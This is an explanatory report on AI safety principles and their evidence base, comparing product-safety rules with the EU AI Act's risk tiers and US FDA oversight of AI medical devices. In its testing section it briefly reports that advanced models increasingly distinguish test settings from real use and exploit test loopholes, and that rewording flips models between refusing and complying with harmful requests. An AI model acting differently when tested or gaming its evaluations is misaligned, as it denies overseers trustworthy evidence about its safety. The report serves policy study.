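# Safety principles for AI development: transparency, pre-deployment testing, safety by design and risk-based regulation

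## What the four principles require and how their effect can be judged

Four principles recur in the laws, standards and company practices that aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from harming people. Transparency means that developers disclose how they built and tested a system. Pre-deployment testing means that they check its abilities, behaviour and failures before releasing it. Safety by design means that they build protections into its data, training, features and default settings instead of adding them after harm appears. Risk-based regulation means stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Regulators first applied all four to products such as medicines, aircraft and household chemicals, and much of the evidence on whether they work still comes from those products.

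The packaging of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) in the United States illustrates all four principles. A 1970 law requires a cap that young children struggle to open, which is safety by design. *Poison Prevention Packaging*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the detailed rules, including a test the cap must pass. Testers ask children aged between three and a half and four and a quarter, in groups of 50, to open the package. At least 85% must fail before a demonstration and at least 80% must still fail after it, while at least 90% of a panel of older adults must succeed. The requirement is risk-based because it applies only to packages that hold more than one gram of the drug in total. A manufacturer may sell one size in an ordinary bottle, for people who cannot manage the cap, if it discloses on the label that the package is for households without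 young children.

### From product safety to AI

Between 2019 and 2023 governments applied these ideas to AI in four texts, none of them legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework groups an organisation's work under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine processes for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The G7 group of large democracies agreed its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers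 of advanced AI in the same year.

On transparency, the OECD asks for enough information that people can understand what a system can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with one, and challenge a result that harms them. Frontier developers usually meet this request with two documents. A system card, released with the model, describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The UK government also wanted developers to report planned training runs, incidents and near misses confidentially to the authorities. It distinguished summary results of tests for dangerous abilities, which the public can see, from the techniques used to bring out those abilities, which could help an attacker.

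Under the UK list, developers start testing before a model exists, using earlier or smaller models to predict what a larger one will do. They test again at set points during training, most extensively between training and release, and again after release. Some tests are fixed tasks with a score. Others are red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. The UK government wanted outside evaluators to have a version of the model without its safeguards and to be able to train it further, because someone who steals or downloads a model can also remove its safeguards and retrain it.

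For safety by design, a developer might remove training data likely to give a model dangerous abilities, train it to refuse certain requests, and switch risky features off by default. The OECD's 2024 revision added that people must be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. Risk-based regulation requires the developer to determine a system's risk tier and meet that tier's duties. A law such as the EU AI Act may set the tiers, or the company may set them itself, deciding in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards and whether it will pause if a safeguard is not ready.

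### Aims without pass marks

None of the four AI texts sets a numerical standard like the 85% that the cap on an acetaminophen bottle must meet. The OECD wants systems that pose no "unreasonable" safety risk, and information "appropriate to the context". The G7 countries asked for measures proportionate to the risks. NIST, in the framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and tells organisations to define a reasonable level themselves where no other guideline exists. The UK government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", but it did ask companies to write thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. In the same passage, it conceded that no set of predefined tests was likely to detect every risk reliably.

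There are decent reasons to let companies choose the standard. The acceptable error rate for a film recommender may be unacceptable for a cancer scanner, and NIST warned that organisations can game or oversimplify a measure. A bad number written into law early could also be hard to remove. But a company that chooses its own standard can follow all four texts and still release a model that most outsiders would consider unsafe.

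Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in the EU AI Act and contrast the Act with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then feed the system many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, without seeing inside it. An advantage is that the value judgement becomes public and stays separate from the measurement. But the method deals with random disturbances, such as small changes in the input to an automatic braking system, and does not cover deliberate attacks. Chatbots are an even harder case. In research that Levy and Perl cite, small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing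 and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time.

### Rules before release and rules after harm

Whoever sets the standard must also decide when it applies. If it applies before release, the maker must first pass a test, obtain a permit, or complete a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body establishes that the product meets legal requirements. If it applies after harm, the maker is free to sell the product, but if it hurts someone, a court may award damages (liability), or a regulator may order a recall or impose a fine. The prospect of paying can also make companies careful beforehand.

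Liability depends on the victim tracing the injury to its cause, which is difficult for a job applicant who never learns that software rejected the application. Recall depends on getting the product back, and the UK government pointed out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. It advised developers to start with small or reversible releases. Rules that apply before release avoid both problems, but they delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. They also rely on somebody foreseeing the harm, and NIST cautions that risks in real use may differ from those measured in the laboratory. Most regulators therefore combine rules before release with liability and recall afterwards, and add post-market monitoring, which means watching a product after release for failures and harm. Levy and Perl would link the two stages more closely by having the failure limit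 set before release also affect who is liable afterwards.

### How a test can reduce harm

For a test to protect people, it has to detect the problem, someone has to act on the result, the remedy has to work in ordinary use, and the harm must not simply move elsewhere. A failure at any of these points can cancel the benefit of the rest.

Dangerous abilities have become harder to detect in the most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The original tests cannot show whether those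 safeguards work in practice.

Medicine caps illustrate the last two conditions, and researchers have disagreed about the caps' effects for decades. The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, while poisonings from related products without caps went up. He attributed this to a "lulling effect", in which parents trusted the caps, left some of them off and grew less careful generally. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator in charge of the caps, estimate in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 children, after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. For prescription drugs alone, the Los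 Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported a 45% reduction in yearly deaths and about 460 lives saved. The CPSC was judging its own rule, but its staff adjusted for the obvious alternative explanations. They also counted deaths, whereas Viscusi looked at poisonings, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other. It seems likely that caps saved lives and that careless use reduced the benefit.

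The other principles depend on similar conditions. Disclosure reduces harm if the information is accurate and reaches someone who can use it to avoid the product or press the maker to improve it. A protection built into the design has to address how harm actually happens and stay in place when users find it inconvenient. Risk tiers help if the dangerous systems fall into the strict tier and the rules for that tier would prevent the harm.

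### Process evidence and outcome evidence

Evidence about a safety rule is either process evidence or outcome evidence. Process evidence shows that people followed the rule, for example by running a test or publishing a report. Outcome evidence shows that people suffered less harm, such as fewer injuries or wrongful decisions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which is process evidence.

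Near-universal adoption of a safety measure can be a poor guide to its benefit, as happened with surgical safety checklists in Ontario. Early studies of these checklists, which operating teams go through to avoid mistakes, reported striking improvements, and Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt them. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The risk of death in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data do not prove checklists useless, since they are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of about a fifth as well as with a slight increase. Some hospitals may also have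 adopted the checklists on paper without fully using them. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health said that most hospitals struggle to implement the checklists.

Outcome evidence can also mislead, especially when it only compares counts from before and after a rule. Deaths of children under five from the products that now need safety caps fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018, according to the CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*. That is a drop of 89%, but accidental deaths among children were falling anyway. When CPSC staff allowed for this in their earlier study of aspirin and prescription medicines, they credited the caps with a reduction of at most 45%.

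The usual remedy is a comparison group, a similar place or population that did not get the rule. Even this can mislead, as a dispute over restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and concluded that grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading, and officials and commentators often cited that figure in the debates. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When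 they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, stood by the decline relative to California as a whole but accepted that it was insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have had spillover effects on nearby counties, which is possible but cannot explain the part of the decline that came before 1998. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the 2003 study's other findings, that inspection scores rose and diners responded to hygiene. So disclosure may well have changed behaviour in Los Angeles without any demonstrated effect on illness. The evidence from New York City is better. Food Safety News, in *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018),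 reported a study in which the city's rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. The comparison with the rest of the state makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but another change that happened only in the city could still explain the fall.

Good evidence about outcomes is scarcer for AI than for restaurants or medicine bottles. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

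### The nine cases

Nine cases provide evidence on how the principles work for AI. The EU AI Act and the American rules for AI medical devices concern risk-based regulation. The driverless car case concerns staged permission to operate and compulsory crash disclosure. Three cases concern pre-deployment testing. China's rules for generative AI services set numerical pass marks, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests but still went wrong, and governments as well as Anthropic tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. New York City's hiring law and the duties on frontier developers in California, New York and the EU concern transparency. Grok's image editing in January 2026 concerns safety by design, because the protections came late.

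## The EU AI Act: sorting systems by risk before sale

The EU AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its method comes from EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a medical device must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. The Act extends this method to systems that rank job applicants, score exams or assess borrowers, where the harm is usually an unfair decision rather than an injury. The duties on these systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

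### The four tiers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four risk tiers in its online overview *AI Act*. They range from a ban to no new duties. A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

| Tier | What belongs in it | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
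| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Nine practices, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use such a system | February 2025 for eight, December 2026 for the ninth |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) or for listed sensitive uses (Annex III) | Set requirements and a conformity assessment before sale | December 2027 for Annex III, August 2028 for Annex I |
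| Disclosure duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes and generators of synthetic content | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026, with four more months for older generators to mark their output |
| Everything else | Most systems | No new duties | None |

The bans cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and predicting from a profile that someone will commit a crime. They also cover several uses of biometric data, such as collecting images of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database, or reading emotions in workplaces and schools. The 2026 amendment added the ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

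A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. Under Annex I, a system qualifies if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and existing EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Under Annex III, a system qualifies if its maker intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that plans business trips is not high-risk, even though it is used in the workplace, because Annex III does not list that use.

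The tiers also overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would have to tell them that they are talking to a machine.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list of the five best candidates. This software falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems intended for recruitment or selection. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of an online help service for companies, includes a nearly identical tool among its high-risk examples. Annex I does not apply, because the software is not part of a regulated product. None of the bans covers it either, although a feature that read applicants' emotions from a video interview might be banned.

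In the Commission's example, the tool is high-risk even though a human recruiter makes the final choice and may override the ranking, because the tool's scores are a primary input to the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says more generally that a maker cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This seems right, because a recruiter with 400 applications may never open the file in 390th place.

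### The duties on a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Article 9 requires the maker to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The maker must identify foreseeable harms, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design where it can, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. For the ranking tool, one such harm might be marking down people with career breaks. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker must examine them for bias. If an employer's past hires were mostly men, a tool trained on data about them may favor men.

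The maker must also write technical documentation for the authorities (Article 11) and build in automatic logging so that investigators can reconstruct what happened (Article 12). It must give the employer instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limits (Article 13). It must design the tool so that a person can understand the output, notice when the tool goes wrong, and override or stop it (Article 14). The tool must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

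The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number, a gap that Levy and Perl criticised. It is also not obvious what accuracy means for a tool that ranks job applicants, because employers rarely find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The maker could report how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool that copied the recruiters' prejudices would do well on that measure.

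Most of the disclosure in these articles goes to employers and authorities. The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. The employer must also follow the instructions, watch for problems and assign oversight to a suitably equipped person. A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

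### When the maker assesses itself

Before sale, the maker must put the system through a conformity assessment. For the ranking tool, Article 43 lets the maker do this itself, without an outside examiner. The maker checks its own documents and quality management against the requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys and appliances, and registers the tool in a public EU database.

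The same procedure applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics. Makers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have followed official technical standards in full. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task, must do the assessment. AI in Annex I products goes through the outside assessment that the existing product law requires.

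Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and national authorities can still inspect a product later. The maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial change, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. But for hiring tools, the maker chooses the tests the Act requires before deployment, sets the thresholds and judges the results. How well this works therefore depends heavily on whether authorities inspect products often enough for careless makers to expect an inspection.

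### A tool that only reformats CVs

Article 6(3) lets the maker take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if the system meets one of four conditions: it (a) performs a narrow procedural task, (b) improves the result of work a person has already completed, (c) detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter, or (d) does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will perform at work, so the ranking tool cannot be exempted.

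The company might sell a simpler version that extracts names, dates and qualifications from CVs and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission gives this as an example of an exempt tool on its employment page. It attributes the exemption to point (d) but describes the work as a narrow procedural task, which is point (a). The slip makes little difference, since a tool can meet both conditions, but it suggests that even officials have trouble distinguishing them.

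Small changes can end the exemption. According to the European Commission, a system that scores documents, or even just labels them "useful" or "less useful", does more than a narrow procedural task. Connecting the CV reader to a ranking module would also end the exemption, because the Commission treats linked components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. Search is the hardest feature to classify. A database that recruiters can search is exempt, but a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist from a CV database is high-risk. Many products probably fall between the two.

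The maker decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says the maker must document its reasoning and register the system, though the 2026 amendment simplified the registration. Registration at least gives authorities a list of companies that have exempted themselves.

An exempt tool can still do harm. If the CV reader fails to recognise foreign degrees, a search for graduates will miss some applicants without anyone noticing. The exemption is based on the assumption that procedural work has little influence on the outcome, which is true only if the software does that work correctly.

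### How reliably people can sort systems

In March 2023 the German organisation appliedAI published a study of 106 AI systems. Under a draft of the Act, it classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a much larger study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe after the law was final, examined 2,451 uses of AI collected from the websites of 628 German start-ups. The researchers assigned each use a risk tier by a vote of five language models, had two experienced reviewers check the result, and gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not place 69 start-ups. Of the remaining 559, they classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as having disclosure duties only and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk, and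 found none that offered a prohibited system.

The share of unclear cases was 11%, compared with 40% in 2023, but the samples and methods differ too much to show that the law has become clearer. The reviewers also saw the models' answer before giving their own, and when they disagreed they settled on the "most reasonable" tier. The models' answer matched the final label for 89.6% of start-ups. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models had put a low-risk start-up in the high-risk tier.

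The institute's comparison does not support its conclusion that the Commission was wrong to estimate, in 2021, that only 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, because the Commission counted applications and the institute counted companies. The start-ups had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to put a company in the strict tier. If high-risk uses were spread randomly among the companies, only about 7% of uses would need to be high-risk to produce the institute's result. They probably cluster in certain firms, such as makers of medical software, so the share is likely to be higher than 7%, but it could still fall within the Commission's range. The researchers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for lack of guidance, which raises their figure.

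The borderline cases are more informative than the totals. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it considers the characteristics of individual employees. A battery monitor's risk tier can depend on whether it performs a safety function in someone else's power grid. A start-up may not know these details when it writes its product description.

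Makers will have to do this sorting themselves, often without a lawyer. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the rules into an online questionnaire and tested it on employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven people classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and another 67 then worked alone. Five of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question about Annex I, which asks whether any of about 20 other EU laws requires an outside assessment of the product.

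The researchers saw participants choose wrong answers. Several, for example, considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended use. But the researchers did not measure how many participants reached the correct tier, and they collected their data before February 2025, when there was less official guidance. So there is good evidence that people find the sorting difficult, but very little on how often they get it wrong.

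Participants opened worked examples and definitions more than any other kind of help, and the Commission's draft guidelines offer plenty of both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) counted over 130 pages of examples and concluded that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), but the Commission did not release the draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

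### The postponement of 2026

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the other changes, some of which narrow the high-risk tier. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the list of products that must meet the full set of high-risk rules, and the AI rules for machinery will come through separate legislation. Smaller companies got simpler paperwork and lower penalties.

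The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards did not exist. The Act leaves the details of its requirements to European standards bodies, and a maker that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the timeline. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

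The European Commission describes standards as "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty." Without them, a start-up would have to pay lawyers to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means, and might have to redo the work when the standard appeared. Authorities in 27 countries might also interpret the phrase differently.

Supporters of the delay could also point to the cost. A 2021 study for the Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. In the institute's own data, the median start-up had raised less than €2.5 million in total, whatever its tier. Compliance could therefore cost such a company a tenth or more of all the money it had raised. The institute, which helps companies comply and received public money for its study, recommended the delay.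 However, the cost forecast predates the final law, and the delay spreads the expense over a longer period without removing it. White & Case advise clients that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

The best argument against the delay is that applicants, borrowers and students judged by these systems will spend up to 16 more months without protections that lawmakers approved in 2024. Companies that prepared on time also gain no advantage over those that waited. Some systems may even stay exempt permanently. The Act originally exempted high-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that cut-off moves with the duties, a ranking tool that goes on sale in 2027 could avoid them for as long as its design stays much the same. Public authorities must bring their systems into compliance in any case,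 but they have until August 2030.

The case for delay is strongest for biometric systems. Their makers may do their own assessments only if they follow the official standards, so starting without standards would have sent all of these makers to notified bodies at once. The case is weaker for hiring tools, whose makers may do their own assessments either way. It is weakest for simple duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell applicants that software helped to judge them. The EU postponed that duty with the rest, but it could have kept the original date for such duties and postponed only those that depend on standards.

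### What sorting by intended use catches and misses

Sorting systems by use has an advantage over sorting them by technology, because a simple model that decides who gets a loan can do more damage than an advanced one that recommends films. The Act regulates the loan model more strictly. The same software can fall into different tiers in different settings. Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a system that grades students, which is high-risk at a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification.

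This approach is weaker when customers do not use a product as its maker intended. A recruiter can paste 50 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The Act has separate duties for the models behind such chatbots, but these do not address hiring. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says it will treat a chatbot as high-risk if the maker presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the maker clearly excludes hiring, an employer that uses the chatbot for it anyway may count as having changed the intended purpose, and may then take on the maker's duties.

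The second half of this solution looks weak. A firm with ten employees is unlikely to know about the rule, and it could hardly write the technical documentation for a model that another company built. Foreseeable misuse also does not affect a system's risk tier. Article 9 requires the maker to plan for such misuse, but only if the system is already classified as high-risk.

A fixed list also excludes some uses that resemble those it covers. A system that predicts whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but one that predicts where crime will happen is not, even though police could use its forecasts to send more officers to the same streets year after year. The Commission reviews the list annually and can add uses that are at least as risky as those already on it. But makers have to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so the official data will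 tend to support the existing list. Evidence of harm from unlisted uses has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, journalists or researchers.

### Whether the tiers rest on measured harm

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the EU has never published a method for calculating risk, either in the original impact assessment or in the guidelines on prohibited practices.

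They show that each part of the definition allows several readings. The probability of harm, for example, depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. For a single applicant the probability of harm is 0.1%, which seems low. But if employers run 100,000 applications through the tool in a year, it will wrongly reject about 100 people, so it is practically certain to harm someone. Similarly, each social media post may do very little damage to a user's mental health, but thousands of posts may do a lot.

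Severity is even harder to measure, because many of the harms are to fundamental rights such as privacy or equal treatment. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on such harms. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. Nobody has a comparable figure for damage to democracy, and the Commission accepted in 2021 that it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money.

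The two parts then have to be combined. The standard formula multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E stands for a possible harm, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. One drawback is that a terrible harm can count as a minor risk if it is improbable enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that lawmakers instead began with the uses that could seriously affect people's rights, and considered probability only afterwards, for instance in the exemption for minor tasks. Lawmakers also weighed the benefits of each use and the burden of regulating it, which is why emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but allowed for medical or safety reasons, such as detecting that a pilot is tired.

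The tiers rest on political judgement about which decisions matter most in people's lives rather than on measured rates of harm. That is a reasonable way to start when data are scarce, but a poor basis for finer distinctions. For example, no one has shown that hiring tools harm more people than the unlisted systems that choose what people see online.

Without a set method, companies can also engage in what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", choosing whichever calculation produces the lower tier. A company that collects no data on harm could report that it has observed none and put the probability at zero. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this tactic by making the exemption depend only on the four conditions and the ban on profiling, with no separate estimate of risk. A company that wants the lower tier would then have to change how it describes its product instead,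 for example by calling a shortlist a search result.

### What nobody can observe yet

Nobody can find out until December 2027 whether the high-risk duties reduce harm. It is unknown, among other things, whether hiring tools will discriminate less once their makers must check for bias, whether makers will classify their products honestly, whether authorities will catch those that don't, and how much compliance will cost in practice. Companies may improve their products before then, but a published plan or a finished risk assessment would only show which steps a company had taken, not whether harm had fallen.

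Even after that date, the effect will be hard to isolate because the duties start on the same day in every EU country, leaving no member state for comparison. Researchers could compare new hiring tools with older ones that the Act exempts because their design has not changed. The comparison would be imperfect, since newer tools may be better or worse for other reasons. It would also require data from before December 2027 on how both groups of tools treat applicants, which researchers would have to start collecting now.

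## AI medical devices in the United States: risk classes with a long record

The United States has sorted medical devices by risk since 1976, so researchers can study how the system has worked in practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has allowed more than a thousand devices that use AI onto the market. Several studies have counted how many of these devices their makers later recalled, and have looked for what the recalled devices had in common.

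### Three classes and three routes to market

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class I contains simple products such as bandages, and companies can sell most Class I products without prior review. Class II contains products of moderate risk, including most software that helps doctors read scans. Class III is for devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them by failing, such as pacemakers. The class largely determines how a company gets its device to market.

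| Route | Which devices take it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo review | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The device itself is safe and effective for its intended use |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

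Suppose a company has written software that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans. To use the 510(k) route, named after a section of federal law, the company looks for a "predicate", a device with the same intended use that is already legally on sale. The new program may work differently, as long as the difference raises no new questions about safety or effectiveness. The company would typically run the program on stored scans labelled by experts and show that it finds bleeding about as reliably as the predicate. If the FDA agrees that the two are equivalent, the company can start selling the program without having tried it on new patients.

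If there is no predicate, the company can request De Novo review, in which it must show directly that its device is safe and effective. Other companies can later use that device as a predicate, so one demanding review may allow many quicker ones.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k). The article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* says that 78% of these products are for radiology and argues that gaps in evidence pass down the chain of predicates. If the first device in a chain had weak evidence, showing that the fifth resembles the fourth adds little evidence that the fifth works. This is a good argument that little is known about how well the devices work, but it does not show that they are bad, since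 a program can work well without proof.

If the company also sells its program in the EU, and EU device law requires an outside assessment of it, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply as well from August 2028.

### Approving updates in advance

A company may want to retrain its software every few months, whereas a pacemaker rarely needs such frequent changes. Ordinarily the company must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave companies another option, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks.

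For the brain scan program, a plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from two new scanner models. The plan might let the company release the new version without another application if it finds at least as many bleeds as the old one in a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. Teaching the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review, because that is a new intended use.

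The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, as part of what TechTarget describes as an effort to simplify the approval of AI devices. Under such a plan, a regulator agrees to a pass mark before the test, whereas the EU AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems set their own. But the value of the pass mark depends on the test data. A company that checks every update against the same scans may gradually tune its software to them, raising its scores without any benefit to patients.

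### Which AI devices companies recall

In the best-known study of recalls, published in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 43.4% of all events came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Even so, about 97% of devices had no recall in their first year, and about 92% had none in their first five.

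Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patient data from stored records or a new trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

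A later study casts some doubt on the size of that link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43. The median time from authorisation to recall was about 15 months. The simple comparison again favours testing:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
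|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The gap shrank once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Where the information was missing, the rate of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The paper still describes this as an increased likelihood of recall because it used a lenient standard, requiring only an 80% probability that the effect pointed in that direction.

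Hardware was a much clearer risk factor. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their figure of 2.8 may partly reflect hardware faults. Ren and colleagues, however, adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, that adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true link probably lies between the two estimates, but neither study can show that missing tests caused the recalls.

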